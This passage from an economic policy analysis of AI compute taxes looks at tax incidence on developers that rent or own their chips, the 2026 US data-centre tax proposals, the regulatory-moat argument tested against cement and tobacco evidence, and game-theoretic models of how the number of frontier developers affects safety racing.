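A developer could avoid the tax by buying its own computers, but this is harder for an entrant. Suppose a developer needs capacity that rents for $1 billion a year and would cost $3 billion to buy. The tax adds at most $100 million a year to the rent. If an entrant's investors want 20 percent a year and an established company can borrow at 6 percent, as in the earlier example, financing the purchase would cost the entrant about $420 million a year more than the established company. The entrant therefore keeps renting and pays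 the tax, which the established company can avoid by buying.

A developer could also avoid the tax by selling itself to one of its cloud suppliers. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would save close to $4 billion a year this way if it rented all its computing power and bore the whole of a 10 percent tax.

### Which developers own their computers

In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition and consumer protection agency, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return, they received shares in the developers or in their revenue, certain rights over their decisions, and commitments from the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships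 could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for other start-ups to get computing power.

The partnerships have since become less exclusive. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27 percent of the company and OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, but gave up its right of first refusal as OpenAI's cloud supplier. Later funding rounds have changed the percentages, so the table dates each stake.

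| Developer | Where its computing power comes from | Cloud companies' stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Mainly Google's own data centres and chips; some capacity from SpaceX | Part of Google |
| Meta | Mainly its own data centres; some rented | None |
| SpaceXAI | Its own data centres; SpaceX also rents out capacity | Part of SpaceX |
| OpenAI | Mostly rented, from Microsoft, Oracle and others | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025; Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in February 2026 |
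| Anthropic | Mostly rented, from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others | Google, about 14% in early 2025; Amazon, which had committed $8 billion by late 2024; Microsoft, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion |

A tax on rented capacity would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic, the current leaders, and largely miss Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. It would also fall on most new developers, except a few such as DeepSeek that had their own chips from the start.

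Part-ownership creates another way to avoid the tax. Suppose a cloud company supplies $10 billion of computing power to a developer it partly owns. It could charge $8 billion and take the other $2 billion in new shares, which would cut a 10 percent tax from $1 billion to $800 million. An entrant that rents from a company that does not want its shares cannot make this deal.

### Three ways to tax a company's own use

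A government can remove the advantage of ownership by taxing installed chips, metered use, or the estimated price of the capacity a company uses itself. The table applies these remedies to the company with 100 blocks.

| Tax | Blocks the owner keeps | Blocks the rival rents | Rent per block, including tax | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | $100m | 0 |
| 10% of rent | 54.8 | 45.2 | $104.8m | $431m |
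| 10% of rent, plus 10% of an estimated price of $60m on own use | 51.6 | 48.4 | $101.6m | $757m |
| $10m on every block, installed or metered | 50 | 50 | $100m | $1,000m |

A charge on every block doesn't change how many blocks the owner keeps and how many it rents out, because the owner pays the charge either way. The owner bears the whole charge in this example because the number of blocks is fixed. Over several years, the owner would build fewer blocks, and rents would rise for everyone.

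Installed chips are fairly easy to count, but a tax on them also applies to idle ones, which is harder on a new developer that has bought chips and is still looking for customers. To be a fair proxy for computing power, the tax would have to be higher on a new chip than on an old one that is a tenth as powerful.

Electricity is the easiest kind of use to meter, and it is the basis of Virginia's surtax. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, would place a federal excise tax (a tax on a particular good or activity) on data centres' electricity. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for a tax tied to energy use that rises with the size of the data centre. These taxes treat owners and renters alike if their rates do not depend on who owns the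 building. But they favour whoever has the newest chips, which do more work per kilowatt-hour, and the richest developers tend to get those first.

To estimate a price, the tax office has to work out what a company would have charged itself. If it uses the going rent, the advantage of ownership disappears. If it uses costs plus a normal profit, the estimate will be too low whenever chips are scarce, since rents then rise well above costs. In the table, an estimate of $60 million for capacity that rents for about $100 million removes roughly two-thirds of the shift towards the owner.

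A value-added tax would also remove the advantage of cloud ownership, because the total tax is the same however many companies a product passes through. But it would tax only what final customers buy, so a training run that never led to a sale would go untaxed.

### The American drafts of 2026

Senator Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee from 2027, released a draft tax on data-centre operators on 23 October 2026. The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says the tax would fund help for workers. According to Mayer Brown, the draft would tax data centres' gross revenue at a rate still to be decided, with a higher rate for facilities used by hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data-centre networks, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google).

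The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's August white paper, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), explains how such a tax could cover a company's own use. It suggests a low single-digit rate. Because an integrated company has no separate revenue from its data centres, the largest companies would pay on their actual receipts or a "deemed minimum", whichever is greater. The minimum would consist of part of the cost of buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as electricity and wages, and a profit margin typical of the technology industry.

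For example, the white paper suggests applying the minimum to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to any data centre that sells more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. The second rule would cover much of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so their cloud suppliers could not avoid the tax by charging them less in return for shares. Companies also could not avoid the tax by financing or guaranteeing a data centre that someone else formally owns.

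The minimum is estimated from costs, so integrated developers would keep some advantage while chips are scarce. At a rate of 3 percent, though, even the full advantage would be less than a third of that in the 10 percent example. The thresholds also seem to exempt a developer with $5 billion of its own data centres and no outside customers, while one that rents the same capacity from a hyperscaler bears part of the tax.

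Only the largest companies would owe tax on assets that date from before 2024. The exemption for other operators is worth little for AI, because most of the chips now in use are newer. Small local data centres that did not sell to a hyperscaler would be fully exempt, so an entrant might find untaxed capacity there. But few small data centres could host a frontier training run, and an entrant that rents from Amazon or Microsoft might bear the higher rate, depending on how the law defines a facility that hyperscalers use.

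According to the white paper, the companies behind the construction boom are the most able to pay the tax and would bear most of it. They probably would in the first years, while supply is inelastic, but developers and their customers would pay more of it later, as the table of elasticities shows. The staff also expect construction to continue at its present pace despite the tax. That would suit a tax meant to raise revenue, but it would be a failure for one meant to reduce the amount of computing power.

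The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the opposite complaint in *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*. It calculates that the tax could push the total tax on data centres above 100 percent of profits in some parts of the country. A tax on revenue can be large compared with profit. At a profit margin of 10 percent, a 3 percent tax takes 30 percent of the profit if the owner cannot pass any of it on. But owners would stop building if a tax took all their profit, and the resulting shortage would push rents up until building became profitable again. The Cato Institute's figure is therefore a better estimate of what owners would pay in the first years than in the long run.

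Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10 percent tax on data centres' gross revenue, the same rate as in the example above. Without a rule for own use like the one in Wyden's white paper, it would strongly favour integrated developers. Senator Bernie Moreno's RECLAIM Act would instead use a 100 percent tax to take back any incentives that state and local governments give to large AI data centres. It would not tax computing power itself, so a data centre without incentives would owe nothing. An operator would owe the same tax whether it sold its capacity or used it, so the tax would give it no reason to integrate.

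The proposals by Wyden, Gallego and Moreno would also end bonus depreciation for data centres, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), the law firm Akin says Congress is more likely to remove such tax breaks than to pass Wyden's whole tax. Akin cites an estimate that Senator Mark Warner's narrower bill, which would only end bonus depreciation for AI data centres, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about $3 billion a year, less than half a percent of the roughly $700 billion that hyperscalers are spending on data centres in 2026.

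Ending this tax break could slightly help new developers, which usually have no profit to deduct from. Those that rent computing power benefit from the break only when their cloud supplier passes on the saving. The Tax Foundation, an American tax policy group, objects that denying the deduction to certain data centres would draw arbitrary lines between companies and might drive AI investment abroad. Wyden's white paper proposes taxing data centres in space but leaves open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers.

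## The argument that AI taxes and rules protect incumbents

Critics of AI taxes often claim that the largest companies would welcome them as a regulatory moat, meaning a rule or tax that protects established firms from new rivals. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate, so well-meant guardrails "double as moats". e15's *Vláda velkých korporátů. Zdanění AI může pomoci stvořit novou aristokracii*, an opinion piece from a Czech business newspaper, makes the argument about taxes. It describes an AI tax as an expensive licence to exist that small start-ups could not afford, and argues that this is why technology billionaires ask for it.

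As a case against a tax or rule, the argument has four premises:

1. The measure costs entrants more than it costs established companies.
2. Without the measure, new companies would have entered.
3. Established companies know this and seek the measure.
4. The lost entry does more harm than the measure prevents.

The argument does not strictly depend on the claim about motives. A tax can keep out new companies even if every established company opposes it, and a good tax is still good if somebody wants it for selfish reasons. But companies know their own costs better than legislators do, so their lobbying is some evidence of whom a measure would help.

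### Why a company might want to be regulated

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule can be worth a great deal to each firm in an industry while costing each voter very little, so firms have more reason to organise than voters do. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use it to control entry. The e15 piece cites him in support, but he made an exception for special taxes on an industry's product, such as those on whisky and playing cards, because he thought they clearly burdened the industry.

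James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1975) asked why governments so often limit pollution directly when most economists would rather tax it. According to Yohe's summary in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, their answer was that polluting firms prefer limits and have the means to press politicians for them. The earlier example of five identical firms shows why firms would prefer limits. The table compares the usage tax of 3 per unit with a limit that cuts output by the same amount.

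| Measure | Total output | Price | Tax revenue | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Usage tax of 3 per unit | 47.5 | 52.5 | 142.5 | 0.25 |
| Limit of 9.5 units for each of the five firms | 47.5 | 52.5 | 0 | 28.75 |
| The same total limit, shared equally among six firms | 47.5 | 52.5 | 0 | 9 |

Customers pay the same price under the tax and the limit, but under the limit the firms keep the money that the government would have collected. The five existing firms gain only if newcomers get no share of the limit. A sixth firm with an equal share could cover its fixed cost, and all six would then earn less than the five do with no tax or limit. Fullerton (2001), in *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, argues more generally that governments can design eight types of policy that are equally efficient but distribute the gains and losses differently.

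Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found a mistake in another part of Buchanan and Tullock's analysis, their model of two people who consume the same good. Yohe adds that economists' general preference for taxes is not entirely justified when costs are uncertain, so a government that chooses a limit has not necessarily given in to lobbying.

Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning counts against the moat argument when the measure is a tax. The five firms in the earlier example would rather have no measure than a usage tax, so they would lobby against the tax. A flat licence fee is different because it drove out one firm and left the other four with higher profits.

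Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showed that a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs. Suppose a rule adds 1 to the unit cost of one of the five firms and 4 to the unit costs of the others. The price rises by about 2.8, so the first firm earns 140 instead of 100 before its fixed cost, while the others each earn 78, too little to cover their fixed costs. In this market, the first firm gains from any rule that raises its rivals' unit costs by more than 1.25 times as much as its own. Among the AI proposals, a tax on rented computing power best fits this pattern of raising rivals' costs more, because companies that own their data centres would avoid most of it.

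### Evidence from cement plants

Earlier sections gave several reasons why an AI tax might cost entrants more than incumbents, including that investors demand higher returns from entrants and that old models escape the tax. No one has yet measured this effect for an AI tax, but economists have measured similar effects in other industries.

Cement is expensive to transport, so American plants compete in regional markets, typically with about four firms each. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required existing plants to obtain operating permits, and new plants to go through an additional environmental certification. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, used data on the industry from 1980 to 1999 to estimate how the amendments changed the cost of entry. Firms do not publish that cost, so Ryan inferred it from when they entered, expanded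 and left. He calculated which costs would make those choices profitable, given what each firm could expect its rivals to do.

The average sunk cost of entry rose by 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million, while the costs of expanding an existing plant stayed about the same. There were 15 entries before the amendments and 4 after them. Ryan then simulated a typical market with two established firms and two potential entrants. With the higher entry cost, all four firms were active about 40 percent less often, and prices were 1.4 percent higher. The larger established firm gained about $33 million, or 6 percent of its profits. The industry estimated that a permit cost $5 million to $10 million, so that firm gained overall. Across all 27 regional markets, Ryan estimates that customers and producers together lost at least $810 million, though with a standard error of $486 million.

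In a simulated market with no established firms, producers' profits fell by about a quarter because every firm had to pay the higher cost. The rule protected only firms that had entered the market before it. A training tax that spares existing models would also favor earlier entrants, but a yearly fee on every model would not.

Industry sources expected certification to add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of a new plant, while Ryan estimates an increase of $40 million. Delays and legal uncertainty could explain part of the difference, but so could other changes after 1990 that made entry less attractive. The 1980s were also an unusual decade, with 51 exits compared with 6 after the amendments.

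### Evidence from cigarettes

In November 1998, 46 American states settled their claims against the largest cigarette companies, which agreed to make yearly payments based on how many cigarettes they sell. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, put the payments for 2004 to 2007 at the equivalent of a 33-cent tax per pack.

The settlement also affected companies that no state had sued, including some that did not yet exist. They could join and make the payments, or put a similar amount per pack into escrow for up to 25 years in case a state won a judgment against them. Viscusi and Hersch describe this as a competitive shield for the companies that settled. According to the Alaska Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (1999), a state that did not pass the escrow law risked losing a significant part of its settlement money. Small companies that already existed could get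 better terms than later entrants. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* explains that existing companies that joined within 90 days paid nothing on sales up to their 1998 level, or up to 125 percent of their 1997 level if that was higher.

A loophole in the original escrow law let a company reclaim any part of its deposit that exceeded the state's share of the national settlement payments. Alabama's share was about 1.65 percent, so a company that sold only in Alabama could get nearly all its money back. The Alabama Department of Revenue's *Allocable Share Amendment* (2004) describes a change that let such a company reclaim only what exceeded the payments it would have made as a member of the settlement. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) endorsed the change to preserve the settlement's public health gains.

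Courthouse News' *Cigarette Dealer Loses Settlement Challenge* reports that the discount cigarette company Xcaliber said Louisiana's version of the change had "destroyed" its ability to compete in its region. A federal appeals court found no antitrust violation. According to Tobacco Law Blog, Missouri was the only state that still allowed the refunds by January 2014, because small wholesalers and retailers had defeated three attempts in a row to end them.

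The payments did not keep new companies out. Bulow and Klemperer's *The Tobacco Deal* (1998) reports that more than a hundred small manufacturers shared perhaps 0.1 percent of the market in 1997. The table shows what happened later, based on NAAG's *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023).

| Year of sales | Companies that settled in 1998 | Companies that joined later | Companies outside the settlement |
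|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 93.6% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 2003 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| 2007 | 84.8% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| 2022 | 76.5% | 13.8% | 9.8% |

Outside companies' share fell after the states closed the loophole, which suggests that the deposits held them back. But if NAAG counts loose rolling tobacco differently, the share fell only from 6.2 percent in 2004 to 5.4 percent in 2007. Viscusi and Hersch find that the concentration index was about 3,330 in both 1998 and 2005, even though two of the largest companies merged in between.

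Newcomers had room to grow because the established companies raised their prices by more than the payments required. Snyder (2007), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jeremy Bulow's estimate that the extra increase was about $2 a carton, roughly what the cigarettes cost to make. The Cato Institute maintains that the deposits were still a barrier, since newcomers were selling cigarettes for as little as $1 a pack when wholesale prices had risen nearly 80 percent. Without the deposits, such cheap brands might have grown much faster.

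Viscusi and Hersch object that new cigarette companies had to share a penalty for harm they could not have caused. This is a good objection to charging them damages, but not to a corrective tax, which charges for the harm a product does now, because a new brand of cigarette is as dangerous as an old one. They also object that a completely safe cigarette would have been charged the same amount, and this objection does apply to a corrective tax. An AI tax per unit of computing power would likewise charge a safe system as much as a dangerous one that used the same amount of computing power.

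The settlement also gave governments a financial reason to protect the established companies. Those companies may be able to reduce their payments if they lose market share and a state has not enforced its escrow law. Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Attorneys Generals to Guard Tobacco Funds* (2006) describes a ruling for the companies in a dispute over this rule. NAAG calculated the possible reduction for 2022 at about $1.5 billion.

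Several states had also borrowed against future payments. When an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion in 2003, the bonds backed by those payments lost a fifth of their value. The e15 piece warns of the same dependence if governments fund pensions from taxes on a few AI companies. This worry is reasonable for a large tax meant to raise revenue, but less so for a small tax meant to reduce risk.

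### Whether new companies would have entered anyway

A tax or rule can deter entry only if some company would otherwise have entered. Cement had 15 entries in the decade before the amendments, and the cigarette market attracted dozens of small companies. At the frontier of AI, only xAI has clearly joined the leaders since 2023, and a 25 percent training tax would raise costs by only about as much as they ordinarily grow in two months.

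In Ryan's study of the cement industry, a 22 percent rise in the cost of entry went with a large fall in the number of entrants, because the last firm to enter a market expects to make little profit. A similar increase might lead a wealthy backer to decide against funding another attempt at frontier AI. But the cost of competing in frontier AI grows several-fold each year, unlike the cost of building a cement plant, so a permanent 22 percent increase would matter less there.

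The premise of the moat argument is much stronger for fast followers. A flat licence fee would burden them heavily, while a training tax with a high compute threshold would mostly spare them. The argument is therefore stronger against flat fees and licences without a threshold than against a training tax with one.

### What AI companies have asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. He said the rules should not burden smaller companies and open-source projects below that level. Some investors and open-source developers saw the proposal as an attempt to shut out competitors. Around the same time, OpenAI was lobbying European officials for lighter treatment of general-purpose models under the AI Act.

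In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of damaging start-ups through "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that an industry controls its own regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that SB 53, a California safety law the company had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. By 2026, several AI leaders were publicly calling for stronger regulation while investing billions of dollars in faster development.

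Much of the industry's lobbying has opposed regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws. That August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Companies and investors would be unlikely to spend this much to stop rules that protected them from competition.

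However, a company can oppose one rule and want another, as the cigarette companies did. Bulow and Klemperer estimate that the settlement proposed in 1997 would have cost the companies about $1 billion a year in profits and raised about $13 billion a year for governments. The companies accepted it because it limited the lawsuits against them and discouraged new competitors, which helped them keep prices high. When Congress raised the payments and removed the legal protections, the companies paid for television advertisements against a "huge tax increase", and the bill failed in June 1998. The terms companies insist on are therefore better evidence of their motives than their stated support for regulation.

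Cigarette companies wanted newcomers to pay, whereas Altman and Anthropic have supported exemptions for small companies. This suggests a different aim, though the kind of exemption matters. Altman's proposal would require a company trying to reach the frontier to get a licence before it had sold anything, while SB 53's full requirements would not apply until its revenue reached $500 million.

The taxes that AI executives have suggested look even less like barriers to entry. Faivre and Cen note that Amodei has emphasised taxes as a way to redistribute income if AI displaces workers, and that a recent OpenAI policy paper revived Altman's idea of an American Equity Fund. In 2025 Amodei suggested that about 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models could go to the government, and acknowledged that this was not in his economic interest. In 2021 Altman proposed that large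 companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5 percent of their market value in shares. Neither tax would charge a new company a fixed amount before it had customers.

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among people who have imagined a compute tax that pays for a universal basic income. But the Musk statement it quotes mentions only government cheques, not a compute tax. The paper's case against the tax is about productivity, not protection for large companies.

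### Common rules as relief from racing

Companies could also support regulation out of self-interest without wanting to keep anyone out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models companies that compete to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), each company might prefer a slower and safer race but cannot easily slow down alone, so rules that apply to everyone can make all of them better off.

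The two motives lead to somewhat different requests. A company that wants to keep newcomers out would favour fixed costs that begin before they have revenue, and would want its own existing models exempt. A company that wants to ease the pressure to race would care most about whether the rules bind its strongest rivals, and would gain little from burdening a start-up far behind them. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the second motive better. Altman's licensing proposal fits both, since the licence would constrain OpenAI's existing rivals as well as new ones.

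The goals of easing the race and having fewer rivals also overlap. In the same model, each additional company makes the race riskier, so a company that sincerely wants to slow down might also be glad if nobody else entered. Sacks and Anthropic could therefore both be partly right.

### Whether the lost entry outweighs the harm prevented

Ryan's estimate of $810 million leaves out the benefits of cleaner air, the law's purpose. At about $6 million per early death avoided, close to the figure the US Environmental Protection Agency used in the 1990s, preventing 135 deaths would offset the loss. But Ryan knew of no firm that had changed its production process by 2009 because of the amendments. The rule had thus raised the cost of entry for nearly two decades without making existing plants cleaner, although lower output reduced pollution somewhat.

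Snyder estimates that the cigarette settlement reduced smoking by 4 percent, but achieving this did not require special terms for newcomers. Bulow argues that an ordinary cigarette tax would have been fairer and would have treated manufacturers more equally. It would also have left the large companies worse off financially, which helps explain why they negotiated a settlement instead. In both industries, the government could probably have prevented the same harm with less protection for established firms.

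For frontier AI, the balance depends mostly on how dangerous another developer would be. In the earlier example of five firms, the fifth cost more to set up than it added in value, so its absence was no loss even before counting any harm from its training run. A newcomer with a distinctive product or better safety methods could be worth much more. The moat argument is most persuasive for fast followers, which help hold down prices without advancing the frontier. A flat fee that drove them out would remove a lot of competition but not much risk, unless their open models are a serious danger.

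## Whether fewer developers race less recklessly

An additional frontier developer can also do harm by changing how the others behave. If a fifth developer leads the other four to skip safety tests to stay ahead of it, keeping it out prevents that harm as well as the risk from its own training runs. Several researchers have modelled this kind of racing, in which developers speed up capability work at the expense of safety to gain on rivals. Most of their models suggest that developers race less when there are fewer of them, but the models differ on how many would have to leave to make much difference.

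### Why each developer takes too much risk

Suppose four developers each own a business worth $500 billion, and one of them can release a model a month early by skipping tests. The early release would earn it $3 billion, of which $2.8 billion would come from customers of the other three. Skipping the tests also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that would destroy all four businesses and do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else.

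The developer's own expected loss is $0.5 billion, so it skips the tests. The other three developers lose another $1.5 billion on average, and the rest of the world loses $100 billion.

If one company owned all four businesses, it would gain only $0.2 billion from the early release, because it cannot take customers from itself. It would be risking $2 billion of its own, so it would run the tests. But it would still ignore the $100 billion in damage to the public, and it would skip the tests too if the early release brought in $3 billion of new business. Having fewer developers addresses the recklessness that comes from rivalry, whereas a corrective tax can also cover that damage.

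### When a single rival is enough

A developer may race even if it thinks a catastrophe would be enormous. Suppose a rival is about to release a system that has a 10 percent chance of causing one. A developer that holds back faces that risk and wins nothing. If it releases its own equally risky system first, it faces the same risk but has a 90 percent chance of winning the prize. The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this result for the timing of deployment and concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter the race.

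The argument depends on only one rival being sure to go ahead, so cutting the number of developers from five to two would not help. It also depends on the first release replacing the rival's. If both systems came into use and each carried an independent 10 percent risk, the total risk would be 19 percent, and a developer would have some reason to hold back.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, also finds that the danger arises once there is a second competitor. In his model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. They all choose the same level of activity, even if some value the prize more than others, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are stable. Additional players make the outcome less reckless, which Polborn notes is unusual for a problem of external costs. On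 this model, a tax that reduced the number of developers from five to four would make the outcome slightly more reckless.

### Why more teams usually means less caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reach a different conclusion in most cases. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

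A team's incentive to cut corners depends on two numbers. The first, μ, is how much ability matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is large, ability usually decides the race, so a team gains little by being careless. The second, e, is the teams' enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is dse/μ. The cost is a greater chance of causing a disaster, which matters only if the team wins, so it is d/n. The two are equal when

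s = μ/(en), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − μ/(en).

If μ is larger than en, teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. Otherwise the risk rises with the number of teams. A team with many rivals probably won't win, so it has less reason to worry about its own mistakes.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to compare two teams with five when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
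|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams makes a disaster less likely only when each team knows just its own ability and ability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and with five teams a weak one is less likely to win. At this level of enmity, extra teams start to reduce the risk once μ, the importance of ability, exceeds about 3.8.

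The bottom row is probably the closest to frontier AI, because developers publish test results and can try each other's released models, although they may keep their newest ones secret. When every team knows every team's ability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second-best team divided by e, capped at 1. A leader with a small lead therefore cuts corners, and the teams further back don't affect its safety level.

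A tax is more likely to drive out weak firms than strong ones. Five teams with μ = 1 face a 67 percent risk, and two teams drawn at random face 42 percent. But if a licence fee removes the three weakest of the five, the gap between the two strongest is the same and the risk is still 67 percent. By the same logic, removing the fast followers in AI would not make OpenAI or Anthropic more careful, since their closest rivals are each other.

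The model has one prize and one possible disaster, which only the winner can cause. It therefore leaves out accidents at other laboratories, which become more likely as the number of training runs grows.

### Resources for speed and for safety

In that model, being safer uses none of a team's resources and only sets it back in the race. But developers also have to divide limited money, chips and researchers between safety and speed, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues build their model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) around this choice. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

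The assumption that the total number of chips is fixed is more realistic for some ways of losing a developer than for others. If a company gives up and its rivals rent its chips, the total stays about the same and the remaining firms can do more safety work. If a tax leads the whole industry to buy fewer chips, the total shrinks, and the outcome depends on how firms respond to having fewer.

In the model, that response depends on a critical number of firms. When there are fewer firms than this, each can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. When there are more, reaching AGI has negative expected value for each firm, but firms race anyway because their rivals are racing and a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the authors work, it may also improve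 safety when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on both safety and speed. Above the critical number, more resources make disaster more likely.

A tax that reduces each firm's resources would therefore delay AGI in either case. It would also make AGI safer in a crowded market, but it could make AGI more dangerous in a small one. Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A training tax that every firm survives would do almost the opposite, since it would take resources from each firm without reducing the number of competitors.

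It is hard to tell whether the number of frontier AI developers, about four or five, is above the critical number, because the theory gives no figure that applies to the industry. In a race above the critical number, a company would be better off if nobody reached AGI. Public calls by AI executives for a slower race are weak evidence that their companies are in this position, because a company that expects to benefit from AGI may still prefer to reach it more safely.

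Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the price of computing power directly. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Whether a higher price makes two identical developers safer depends on three numbers:

- α, the percentage by which safety improves when safety work gets 1 percent more computing power;
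- β, the same for performance;
- θ, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent.

Raising the price of computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and a developer doubles its computing power for both purposes. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19 percent, so a tax on computing power would increase the risk. If θ is 1.5, those odds fall by 16 percent, so a tax would reduce the risk.

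Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues also assume that no developers enter or leave, so their result covers only how a compute tax affects the behavior of existing developers. They obtained it by solving the model for many sets of parameter values rather than by a general proof.

### How much the number of developers might matter

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a quantitative model of the race between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. Laboratories that reach the more advanced AI earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but slower capability research gives safety research more time to catch up. A catastrophe at one laboratory would destroy the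 value of all of them.

Gan works out when a laboratory would accept one more month of delay. Let V be the amount by which that month would reduce the total hazard if every laboratory took it. With N equal laboratories, each is responsible for 1/N of the hazard, so delay by one of them reduces it by V/N. The delay costs that laboratory r, the monthly interest rate, because its earnings arrive later. It also costs it κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances of winning, where κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A laboratory therefore accepts the month if

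V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the hurdle, and a higher hurdle means faster research. If one rule set the pace for all the laboratories, the hurdle would be only r, because delay would not change anyone's chance of winning and the industry would take the whole hazard into account.

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and κ at 7.5 percent. With these values, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize is 60 percent of the industry's value with two laboratories, 50 percent with three and 43 percent with four.

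| | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With four laboratories, research uses all the computing power except the 5 percent that Gan reserves for safety, so a fee that reduced five laboratories to four would not lower the risk. Going from three to two would lower it by 22 percentage points. If N is 1, the formula gives the same hurdle as the common rule, so going from two to one would lower the risk by another 47 points. As in Polborn's model, the first rival makes the largest difference.

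The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the results here are not forecasts. Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would each use half their computing power for research. The row for three laboratories is therefore an input, and the model's results are the differences between that row and the others.

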